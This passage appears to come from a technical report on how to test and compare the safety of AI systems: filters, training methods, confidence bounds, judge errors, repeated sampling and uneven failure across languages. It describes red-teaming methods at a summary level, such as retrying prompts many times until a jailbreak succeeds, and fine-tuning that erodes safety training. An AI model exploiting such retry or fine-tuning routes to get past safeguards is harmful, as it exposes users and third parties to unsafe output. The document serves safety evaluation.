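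The first row includes ranking because a looser threshold can let through a few unsafe answers that the reward model scores very highly. The filter's error rate might then rise by a tenth of a percentage point while the rate of unsafe releases rises by several points. The last row includes the filter's error rates because they are averages over the generator's answers, and a new generator produces different answers.

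## Testing whether two systems meet the same safety floor

Testing whether two systems meet the same safety floor requires checking each one against that floor. Testing whether one system is as safe as the other is a separate task that usually takes far more data.

### Fixing the rules before the results arrive

Before running the test, the tester writes down the harm definition, the prompts, the judge and the margin, which is the largest difference between the systems that would still count as unimportant. Someone who has already seen the results can often choose rules that a favoured system passes. *PRISM* (2026), a study of changing the internal activations of models that call tools, labels its test of a ±7 percentage point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were in.

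*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is a good example to follow. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses, scoring rules and a margin of ±2 points before collecting data, and lists the later departures from that plan. The study covers 60,112 answers from six models on four safety benchmarks. Where another model judged the answers, software first removed signs of which set-up had produced them. The registered rules also excluded the 625 empty answers. A tester comparing filters should count empty answers as abstentions, because withholding answers is part of what a filter does.

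The tester should run each system as its users will meet it, with the same instructions, tools, filter and retry rule, because testing the model alone can miss changes caused by the rest of the system. Gringras compared models that received each question directly with the same models inside a scaffold (software that organises a model's work). One scaffold split each question into parts for the model to answer separately, which lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 7.3 percentage points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

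The plan should also set the number of runs per prompt, because a model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run matched the majority verdict of 20 runs on 92.5% of prompts, and three runs matched it on about 95%. For a safety floor, though, the tester should measure the share of unsafe answers, not the majority verdict. If 9 of 20 answers to a prompt are unsafe, the majority verdict is "safe", yet nearly half the users who send that prompt get an unsafe answer.

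### What the unsafe rate is a share of

Suppose two systems receive the same 10,000 requests. Each writes one candidate answer per request and abstains if its filter rejects it.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe candidates | 2,000 | 300 |
| Abstentions | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers released | 4,000 | 9,000 |
| Unsafe answers released | 20 | 30 |
| Unsafe answers per request | 0.20% | 0.30% |
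| Unsafe share of released answers | 0.50% | 0.33% |
| Share of unsafe candidates released | 1% | 10% |

System A is safer per request, but system B is safer per released answer. Only A would meet a floor of 0.25% per request, and only B would meet a floor of 0.4% of released answers.

The rate per request measures how often the service does harm. The rate per released answer, or residual unsafe rate, matters more to a user deciding how far to trust an answer they have received. The share of unsafe candidates released is the filter's false acceptance rate. System A has a much better filter, but its generator writes nearly seven times as many unsafe candidates. System A also abstains on 60% of requests, so a report that gave only its 0.20% figure would leave out most of what users experience.

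The rate per released answer can also mislead because the two systems answer different requests, and System A may have answered only the easy ones. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) addresses a similar problem in AI agents, which can do harm after calling a tool only if they call it in the first place. When it compares harm after a call in two languages, its paired analysis uses only the requests that led to a call in both. A tester could likewise compare two filters on the requests that both systems answered, but should still report the rate per request, since this comparison leaves out every request that only one system answered.

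Published figures sometimes mix denominators. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports that the model gave an answer more harmful than a fixed refusal in 4 cases among 328 prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the model answered each prompt five times, so the evaluation judged 1,640 answers but counted results by prompt. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its five answers was harmful, the share of harmful answers could be from 0.24% to 1.2%.

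Unequal numbers of attempts cause similar confusion. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that reported success rates of 31% and 89%. The first method got one answer per prompt, whereas the second generated 392 and submitted the most promising to the judge. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also got an older Llama model to comply with 83% of a set of prompts only by sampling 50 answers to each. A tester who gives an attacker 50 attempts against one system must therefore allow 50 against the other. If a system generates 16 candidates for a request and releases one, that counts as one attempt, because the user sees one answer.

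### How many trials a floor needs

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have an unsafe rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, approximately 3/n. For 520 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.57%. A developer needs 299 trials without a failure to support a floor of 1%, and about 3,000 to support a floor of 0.1%.

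A system that only just meets the floor will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half of what a 0.1% floor allows, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. The tester can allow one failure by planning about 4,750 trials, or two with about 6,300. The tester has to fix the number of trials in advance, because one who keeps adding trials until the limit drops below the floor will pass systems that should fail.

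Kaur's calculations also show that a clean result provides little evidence about how often rare harms occur. A system is about 14 times as likely to get through 520 trials without a failure if its true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so a clean result is fairly strong evidence for the lower rate. But a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%.

When a test finds a few failures, the standard tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* also starts from. The upper end of a 95% interval is the true failure rate at which a test of the same size would find that few failures or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The lower end is the rate at which it would find that many or more only 2.5% of the time. For the 2 failures in 2,447 that Redwood's filter allowed, the interval runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%,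 so the upper end is about 30 times the lower.

Comparing two systems takes more trials than checking one against a floor. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates p₁ and p₂, using the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials per system. Telling 0.5% from 1% takes about 4,700 trials, and telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Kaur estimates that a test of that size would detect the difference between 0.5% and 1% only 23% of the time, even with a slightly more lenient significance test.

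Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. If every prompt that defeats the safer system also defeats the other, about 7,900 prompts are enough to distinguish a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% failure rate. Using the same prompts doesn't reduce the number needed if the systems fail on unrelated prompts.

All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a system that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

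effective number of trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ measures how closely results within a template agree, from 0 to 1. With ten prompts per template and ρ = 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the 23,500 trials become nearly 45,000. The correction is approximate, so Kaur recommends also reporting an interval that models the clustering directly.

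Few developers publish enough for others to do this. In a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures for leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures reported the level of agreement between related results.

### Why finding no difference isn't showing equivalence

In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how well models adapt to a user's state, human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases when the model followed an added policy and in 1 of 72 when it didn't. The difference of 6.9 percentage points was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the policy had no effect on safety. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight improvement to nearly 16 extra failures per 100 cases. *PresenceBench* therefore doesn't claim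 that the policy reduces safety, and leaves the imbalance for later work to test.

In a large study, by contrast, even a small difference can be statistically significant. One of Gringras's scaffolds, which lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools, lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. That difference was statistically significant because the study had so many answers, but it fell within the registered margin of ±2 points.

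A non-inferiority test directly checks whether the difference between the two systems is small enough. The tester starts by assuming that the new system's unsafe rate is higher than the old system's by at least a set margin, and drops that assumption only if the data rule it out. In practice, the tester calculates a confidence interval for the new rate minus the old rate, and accepts the new system only if the upper end is below the margin. A small sample produces a wide interval, which makes equal safety harder to claim, not easier. On the *PresenceBench* data, the version with the added policy would fail at any margin up to 15.7 points.

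Showing equivalence requires both ends of the interval to lie within the margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) describes the usual method, a pair of one-sided tests, and reports the smallest margin its data support, so readers who would have chosen a different margin can draw their own conclusions. For a safety floor, non-inferiority is normally enough, because it is acceptable for the new system to be safer.

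The margin has to be small compared with the floor. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) uses a margin of ±3 points to test whether a method for speeding up text generation changes a model's safety scores. That may be reasonable when a benchmark produces many failures. But if the old system is unsafe 0.1% of the time, a new system could be unsafe almost 3.1% of the time and still pass.

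A tighter margin requires many more trials. If both systems have a true unsafe rate of 0.1%, a tester needs about 15,700 trials per system for an 80% chance of showing that the new one is no more than 0.1 percentage points worse. Halving the margin to 0.05 points raises the number to about 63,000. Losses within the margin can also add up over time. If ten successive versions are each 0.1 points worse than the last, the system ends up a full point worse. The tester should therefore compare every new version with the floor as well as with its predecessor.

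### When the judge is wrong

More trials reduce random error, but they don't correct a judge's mistakes. Let u be the true unsafe rate, c the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average,

measured unsafe rate = cu + f(1 − u).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. In their example, half of each system's answers are unsafe, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. That equal accuracy hides a difference in the judge's errors. It catches 90% of the first system's unsafe answers and wrongly flags 30% of its safe ones, compared with 76% and 16% for the second system. The measured unsafe rates are therefore 60% for the first system and 46% for the second.

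False alarms distort the measured unsafe rate most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. A system with a true unsafe rate of 0.1% will have a measured rate of 1.09%, and one with twice the true rate will have a measured rate of 1.18%. More than nine in ten of the first system's flagged answers are safe.

People can correct this with fairly little work by checking every flagged answer, about 109 in 10,000 for the first system. The unsafe answers that the judge missed are harder to find because they are scattered among nearly 9,900 others. The tester can estimate how many the judge misses by giving it answers that people have already found to be unsafe. Each system needs its own set of these answers, because the judge may miss more from one than from the other.

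An automated judge might miss more harm in one system's answers than in another's because the two systems write in different styles. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers in different styles. People's verdicts hardly changed, but some automated judges missed considerably more harm when the answers read like stories. Critique-and-revise training changes how a model writes, so this could skew a comparison between it and a filter. A judge can also do well on one kind of answer and badly on another, as the HarmBench classifier did with factual questions.

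Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, used one classifier as both filter and judge while searching for the best combination of safety instructions and filter settings, and acknowledges that this hides the classifier's mistakes. The classifier may also have counted refusals as successful jailbreaks. With no added safety instructions and a filter that replaced any answer scoring 0.5 or higher with a stock refusal, it still counted 90% of jailbreak attempts as successful. If the judge used the same cut-off, it can't have been flagging the model's own answers, because the filter released only those that scored below 0.5. It was probably flagging the stock refusals because it scored each one together with the harmful prompt.

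Whether a system passes can also depend on the judge. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of making a small Qwen model safe without too many refusals, and had two automated judges score the answers to harmful prompts. The best method was safe 81% of the time according to Llama Guard and 92% according to OpenAI's moderation service. The worst scored 65% and 80%. Lu and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same, which is nearly right, though second and third place swapped by one point. A stable ranking is little help with a safety floor, because the floor is an absolute level. If the floor required 85% of answers to be safe, all five methods would fail under Llama Guard and four would pass under the moderation service.

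Simple keyword rules can be worse. Gringras rescored the answers with a rule that looked for typical refusal phrases and found that the rule would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

### Two ways of using Jev

The two filters that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested both used Jev's estimate of the probability that a text is harmful. The input filter blocked any prompt that scored 0.5 or higher. The tiered filter blocked prompts at 0.9 or higher and let through those below 0.3. For prompts in between, the generator wrote an answer, and Jev reviewed that answer without the prompt.

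The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and from XSTest, whose safe and unsafe prompts use similar wording. All 250 harmless prompts came from XSTest.

| | No filter | Input filter | Tiered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts answered, of 720 | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
| AdvBench prompts answered, of 520 | 349 (67.1%) | 2 (0.4%) | 3 (0.6%) |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered, of 200 | 178 (89.0%) | 15 (7.5%) | 37 (18.5%) |
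| Harmless prompts refused, of 250 | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |

The better system depends on the floor. If we treat the prompts as a random sample, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of harmful prompts answered is about 3.5% for the input filter and 7.1% for the tiered one. With a floor of 4%, only the input filter passes. With a floor of 8%, both pass, and the tiered filter is the better choice because it has a lower refusal rate. With a floor of 6%, the tiered filter passes on its measured rate, but the test is too small to show with 95% confidence that its true rate is below the floor.

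The choice of prompts matters as much. The two filters differ by one prompt on AdvBench, but the tiered filter answers more than twice as many of the unsafe XSTest prompts as the input filter. A tester who used only AdvBench would probably choose the tiered filter for its lower refusal rate.

A fair comparison also depends on how each filter's thresholds are chosen. When Cognetti and Krishnamachari raised the input filter's threshold to 0.765, it refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the same as the tiered filter, and answered 4.6% of harmful ones, against the tiered filter's 5.6%. With new thresholds, the tiered filter answered only 3.9% of harmful prompts. But the researchers chose these thresholds using the same prompts they tested them on. In a separate check, they chose thresholds on 60% of the prompts, allowing at most 10% of harmless prompts to be refused, and tested them on the rest.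 Both filters then answered 2.8% of harmful prompts and refused 14.0% of harmless ones, so the tiered filter no longer had an advantage and both exceeded the 10% limit.

The generator had only 1.5 billion parameters. A larger or better-trained one might refuse most of the harmful prompts itself, which would leave much less for a filter to improve.

A more basic difficulty is that a prompt can count as answered even if the answer is harmless. The study counted a prompt as answered if Jev let through an answer that contained none of 14 typical refusal phrases. One of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered generator's answers to harmful prompts and found that 6 were safe. The rule also misclassified a harmless answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal.

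This way of counting probably favours the input filter. The tiered filter reviews answers so that it can release a harmless reply to a suspicious question, but the test counts every such reply as a failure. For example, the input filter blocked the question "Where can I find people to shoot?", while the tiered filter released an answer that Jev gave a harm score of 0.01. The test would also penalise a model trained to give safe guidance instead of refusing. Human review of the 17 answers released by the input filter and the 40 released by the tiered filter would show how much of the gap is real.

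## Whether an equal safety floor means equal safety

Suppose a tester uses a large sample, has people check the judge's verdicts, and finds that two systems each released an unsafe answer on 0.1% of requests. The systems may be equally safe, but that conclusion depends on assumptions the tester cannot check with this test.

### From equal rates to equal safety

A rough formula for the harm a system does in a year shows what the conclusion leaves out:

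total harm = requests × unsafe rate × average harm per unsafe answer + harm that the floor does not count.

A safety test measures the unsafe rate, for one set of prompts at one time. Two systems with equal rates are equally safe only if the following also hold:

- The floor covers all the harms that matter.
- Both systems' failures are equally severe on average.
- People use the systems much as the tester did.
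- People don't retry a prompt until it fails.
- Neither system changes after the test.

The inference can work well for the access-key chatbot. Its one serious harm is leaking the key, and every leak does about the same harm because the company has to replace the key. Suppose customers send much the same messages every month, each message gets one answer, and the company retests after every update. If each of two versions leaks the key on 100 of 100,000 messages drawn at random from real traffic, the 95% interval for each runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. Each will leak the key about 1,000 times in the next million messages, so the company has little reason to prefer either on safety grounds.

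A filter, a trained model and a selector tend to fail in different ways, so their hidden differences are partly predictable. We therefore often know something about which system has the more severe failures or the more persistent users. Without that knowledge, there would be no reason to favour one system, and equal safety could be the best guess even if the premises of the inference were doubtful.

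### Uncounted harms and unequal severity

Every safety floor covers only the harms included in its definition of harm. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind defined toxic language as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. They point out that this definition leaves out stereotypes that appear only over many answers. Two models could both have a toxicity rate of zero even if one makes the doctor a man in 95 of 100 stories and the other does so in 55.

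A safety floor also usually leaves out drawbacks that aren't obvious from any single answer. For example, the over-trained Constitutional AI models, which gave formulaic reassurances, could have passed a strict harmlessness test.

Severity is easier to measure, but a single pass-or-fail rate omits it. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 9,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful ones, varying only the answers paired with the harmful ones. One version was trained on answers from an existing safety-trained model, and another on answers that explained why the particular request was harmful, a method called NEST.

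GPT-4o then rated how specific and usable any harmful content was, on a scale from 1 to 5. With a cutoff of 3 or higher, the NEST model gave usable harmful content on 20.8% of 520 prompts and the other model on 21.9%. With a cutoff of 4, the order reversed, with 5.2% for NEST and 3.3% for the other model. That difference is about 27 answers against 17, so the reversal could be chance. Even so, the two models would have looked nearly identical under a safety floor that used the cutoff of 3.

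In the human ratings in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the two training methods differed by only three points on safety, but one produced a third fewer clearly unsafe answers than the other. A developer can account for severity by setting two floors, such as at most 1% unsafe answers overall and at most 0.01% severe ones. Supporting the stricter floor takes a lot of testing, about 30,000 independent trials without a severe failure.

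### Prompts that the test left out

Two systems can match on ordinary prompts and differ under attack, as Redwood's filters did. They can also differ on prompts not intended as attacks. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found that rewording harmful questions, without trying to defeat the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They concluded that the risk measured for one wording is a poor guide to behaviour in use.

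A benchmark usually contains one wording of each question. Suppose a system gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries to the benchmark's wording and once in 100 to a common paraphrase. If half of users choose the paraphrase, the average risk is about 50 times what the tester measured. A second system with the same benchmark score might give a harmful answer only once in 10,000 tries to either wording.

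The choice of benchmark has the same effect on a larger scale, as Cognetti and Krishnamachari's results on AdvBench and XSTest showed. A tester can reduce the problem by including several natural wordings of each question and reporting results separately for each source of prompts.

### What happens when people try again

Imagine two systems that both have an average unsafe rate of 0.1%. In the system with even risk, every prompt has a 0.1% chance of an unsafe answer. In the system with concentrated risk, 1% of prompts have a 10% chance and the rest have none. If somebody sends every prompt 50 times, the results are very different:

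| | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, one try per prompt | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance that a vulnerable prompt has failed after 50 tries | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| Share of all prompts that have failed after 50 tries | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Average number of unsafe answers per prompt over 50 tries | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The second row comes from 1 − 0.999^50 and 1 − 0.9^50. In the system with even risk, every prompt counts as vulnerable.

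Which system is worse depends on the harm. For a weapon recipe, concentrated risk is usually worse if one of the weak prompts asks for it. Whoever finds that prompt can publish it, and nearly everyone who copies it will succeed within 50 tries. If the risk is spread evenly, a published prompt works no better than any other, and an attacker would need about 5,300 tries to be as likely to succeed. A developer could stop most such attempts by limiting repeated requests.

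Evenly spread risk is worse when an attacker has many separate targets and needs to succeed against only some of them. Someone who wants defamatory articles on 1,000 people, and tries each request 50 times, would get articles on about 49 people from the system with even risk and about 10 from the one with uneven risk.

When unsafe answers harm the person asking, such as dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder, both systems give the same total number of them. But if questions about eating disorders make up the weak 1%, those users get an unsafe answer one time in ten. Many people would think that is worse than spreading the same number of failures across all users. Concentrated failures are easier to fix, though, once the developer has found the weak prompts.

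A test with one answer per prompt cannot distinguish these systems, because both fail on one prompt in 1,000. Sampling 20 answers to each of 500 prompts would often reveal the difference. Both systems would produce about 10 unsafe answers in 10,000, but these would nearly all come from different prompts if the risk is even, and from about five prompts at most if it is concentrated.

### Evidence from repeated sampling

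Real systems show such differences. When Chouldechova and colleagues varied the sampling settings on 160 prompts, the share of attacks that succeeded on the first try hardly changed. But as they raised the temperature, which makes a model's word choice more random, the risk spread to more prompts. Success rates were then very high if an attack counted as successful when any of many tries worked. The smaller of two Llama 2 chat models was an exception, because its first-try rate also rose noticeably.

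Angell and colleagues measured the effect of retries on five safety-trained models, using 313 harmful questions and no jailbreak. In one test, each model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token. In the other, it answered each question 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer, one try | Questions with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 tries |
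|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each failed on five questions in the first test, so a tester would have called them equal. After 10,000 tries, their failure rates were 10 points apart. Phi-4 had failed on only two fewer questions in the first test, but its failure rate after 10,000 tries was less than half of Qwen's.

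A model judged these answers, and with so many tries even rare false alarms matter. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of questions. If the judge had the same false-alarm rate for every model, Olmo's result would limit that rate to about one in 50,000, which would explain at most 18 points of any model's figure. But the rate may differ between models, so people should check a sample of the flagged answers.

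Few developers can afford 10,000 answers to every question. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = average of [h × (original model's probability of the answer) / (altered model's probability of the answer)],

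where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate risks of around one in 10,000. It requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities, so an outside auditor usually couldn't use it on a proprietary model.

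*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature setting, and reports that testing with only a few answers greatly underestimates the risk in use. This is true for an individual prompt, because a few answers will usually include no failures. It need not be true for the average risk across prompts, since one answer to each of many randomly chosen prompts gives an unbiased estimate. Extra answers per prompt are most useful for showing how risk varies between prompts.

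Selection probably concentrates risk. In the earlier example with 16 candidates, nearly all the remaining unsafe releases came from the hard prompts. A selector with the same average unsafe rate as a trained model may therefore fail on fewer prompts, but more often on each of them. This is a prediction from the arithmetic and would need to be tested on real systems.

### What happens when the system changes

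Developers often train a model further after its safety training, for example to make it better at a particular task. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the effects of different kinds of safety training last afterward.

In one experiment, Alpaca-7B generated 50 answers to each prompt, and a cost model removed those it classified as harmful. The researchers used one of four rules to choose a preferred answer from the rest, then trained Alpaca-7B to favour answers like it. Afterwards they trained it on ordinary, harmless instructions. The table shows the share of harmful answers at each stage. Higher perplexity means less probable text.

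| Rule for choosing the preferred answer | After safety training | After further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Random safe answer | 11.9% | 61.0% |
| Safe answer with the highest perplexity | 12.9% | 65.8% |
| Best combination of safety and helpfulness (NEST) | 13.3% | 60.8% |
| Safe answer with the lowest perplexity | 14.8% | 58.6% |

Random choice looked safest at first, but the rule that had looked worst finished best. However, the final gap between these two rules is only 2.3 points. If the researchers used the same 520 prompts as in most of the paper, that is about 12 answers, a difference chance could easily produce. The initial gap of 2.9 points is also uncertain, and the paper gives no error bars for either. The evidence is solid that harmful answers became four to five times as common under every rule.

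The absolute figures also need caution because they vary between tables, presumably due to different settings. In another table, NEST's harmful rate on the same model is 58.1% after safety training and 84.4% after further training.

Fine-tuning on written answers tests the inference better because some pairs of models started at the same safety level. In each pair below, one model learned to answer harmful requests with stock refusals and the other with NEST explanations. The "deep" variant extends safety training beyond an answer's first few words. The "delayed" variant puts a sentence of the model's natural output before the safe answer. Each figure is an average over three runs.

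| Model and variant | Training answers | Harmful answers at first | After further ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, deep | Stock refusals | 15.7% | 85.2% |
| Mistral-7B, deep | Explanations | 15.4% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, delayed | Stock refusals | 31.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, delayed | Explanations | 30.6% | 59.0% |

Both pairs would have looked equal in a safety test, but one ended 11 points apart and the other 12. These are only two pairs from a much larger table, but in all nine comparisons that differed only in whether the training answers were stock refusals or NEST explanations, training on the explanations ended with fewer harmful answers.

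A model's initial safety score can be even more misleading when the underlying models differ. After preference training on the dataset's own labels, Mistral gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of prompts, or one failure in three runs of 520, while Vicuna gave them to 7.6%. After further ordinary training, the rates rose to 75.4% for Mistral and 48.5% for Vicuna. If the safety floor had allowed harmful answers to at most 1% of prompts, Mistral would have passed and Vicuna would have failed, even though Vicuna kept far more of its safety after further training.

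Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to forget because it has little connection with the request. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, in roughly 100 training steps. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Answers used in training tended to be retained better when their perplexity was lower, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.67 within each model and dataset. Across all settings, the correlation was only 0.28, so perplexity is at best part of the explanation.

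The further training need not resemble the original safety data. After training on school mathematics, a Llama model that had learned stock refusals refused 16.2% of harmful prompts, down from 60.6%. A version that had learned explanations refused 34.2%, down from 67.7%.

None of these models went through critique-and-revise training. The revisions in that training resemble the explanations in these experiments, since they often engage with the request and give a reason for objecting. This similarity might help the training last, but that would need to be tested.

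Further training of the generator does not change an external filter's classifier, so the filter can still catch many of the extra unsafe drafts that result. If Mistral's rate of unsafe drafts rose to 75.4% and the classifier still passed only 1% of them, a system that refuses after one rejection would release an unsafe answer to about 0.75% of harmful requests. If the filter is switched off, however, the generator's answers immediately go out unchecked. The developer can switch it back on just as quickly, whereas restoring lost safety training means training the model again.

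Other changes can have similar effects without retraining the generator. For example, two constrained best-of-N systems both started at 9.1% with one candidate, but diverged as the number of candidates rose to 256 because they used different reward models.

### Who receives the failures

An average can also hide large differences between groups of users. Researchers found this in early attempts to make language models less toxic.

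In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One method fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text. Another, which they called filtering, simply drew ten continuations and returned the least toxic. Crowdworkers compared each method's continuations with those of the original model and judged that all four methods reduced toxicity. The continuations were generated from 50 prompts taken from tweets in African American English and 50 equivalents in what the paper calls White-Aligned English.

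Quality was consistently lower for the prompts in African American English. The biggest drop was in staying on topic, where all four methods did worse than the original model. Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the toxicity labels that all the methods used. Crowdworkers unfamiliar with the dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups. As a result, both fine-tuning and selection can suppress the dialect and mentions of these groups along with the toxicity.

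Welbl and colleagues found a similar effect in a model with 1.4 billion parameters. Removing toxic documents from its training data made it worse at predicting text of every kind, but especially African American English and text about some marginalised groups. They also tested a filter that drew up to four continuations and released the first with a very low toxicity score, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. With this filter, 5% of non-toxic prompts produced at least one continuation among 25 that an automatic scorer rated toxic, compared with 44% without it.

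The filter seemed to affect all groups about equally, but Welbl and colleagues warn that their measure could hardly have shown otherwise. They used loss per token, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of drafts, it can raise the loss on a text of n tokens by no more than

−ln(ε)/n per token.

If a filter accepts one draft in ten and the text is 20 tokens long, the loss can change by at most 0.12, which is small for a model whose loss was about 3.4. That limit would apply even if the filter rejected every text that mentioned a woman.

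Automatic scores can also exaggerate differences. After the training data was cleaned, the scorer labeled a continuation toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% in White-Aligned English. But people who rated 100 samples for each dialect found similarly low toxicity in both. The evidence was stronger for a difference in how well the models handled the dialects.

These models are old, but newer systems still treat language communities unevenly. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sabadin, Harding and Kingston tested three guard models, which are safety classifiers built from language models, in eleven languages. They used hateful statements without slurs or explicit insults, and harmless statements that resembled hate speech. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard model.

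| Language | Harmless statements flagged | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 19.9% | 77.1% |

The model misses three-quarters of hateful statements in Hindi, yet it would seem to serve Hindi speakers best if judged only by false alarms. The problem would not be visible in the overall miss rate either, which would be 12% if 95% of hateful statements were in English and 5% in Hindi.

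Chance alone produces some gap between the best and worst languages. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that ten languages with the same true error rate of 10%, tested on 100 cases each, would show a gap of about 9 points. The observed gap is 68 points. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem. The 8-billion-parameter guard model was better than the smallest one at separating hateful from harmless statements in English, but almost no different in Hindi.

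Developers built the guard models to judge requests to a chatbot, so moderating hate speech was outside their intended task. Two of the three researchers also work for a company that builds detection systems. The results are good evidence that a classifier's errors can vary greatly by language, but they don't measure its miss rates as a chatbot filter.

*Not Safe for All* (2026) examines how safeguards for text-to-image systems treat dialects of English. One safeguard, PromptGuard, censored 43.6% of harmless prompts in African American English, 23.4 percentage points more than in Standard American English. Another filter blocked harmless prompts in Chicano English 28 points more often. The gaps for Indian English were close to zero. Adding a similar number of typos to standard English didn't reproduce the pattern, which suggests that the safeguards reacted to the dialect itself.

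Reward models can carry the same problem into selection and preference training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. When software converted the prompts and answers into African American English, accuracy fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. One model scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when a prompt in standard English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but reversed that ranking when the prompt was in the dialect.

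All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English than to the converted answers. On texts written by people, the results were mixed, and 11 of the 17 slightly or moderately favored African American English. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from unnatural conversions. The accuracy test has the same weakness because it used only converted text.

A developer can check for uneven service by setting a separate safety floor for each language or dialect and reporting false rejections alongside unsafe answers. This multiplies the number of trials, since each group needs a sample large enough to support its own floor.

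### Secondary risks by approach

No published study appears to have compared a hard rejection filter, critique-and-revise training and best-of-N selection in the same test. The closest comparisons are partial. Xu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with selection, but their fine-tuning involved no critiques. *Safety Game* compares a threshold filter that releases the most helpful remaining candidate with a best-of-N rule that ignores safety.

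*COMPASS* (2026) compares filters with a training method for AI agents that search the web. The filters, which screened queries and documents, reduced harmful answers only slightly and made the system up to 11.6 times slower, while the trained agent gave harmful answers least often. However, the researchers developed the training method themselves, and it doesn't use critique and revision as Constitutional AI does. The delay also depends heavily on the filter's design. Anthropic's newest classifiers add only about 1% to the cost of running the model.

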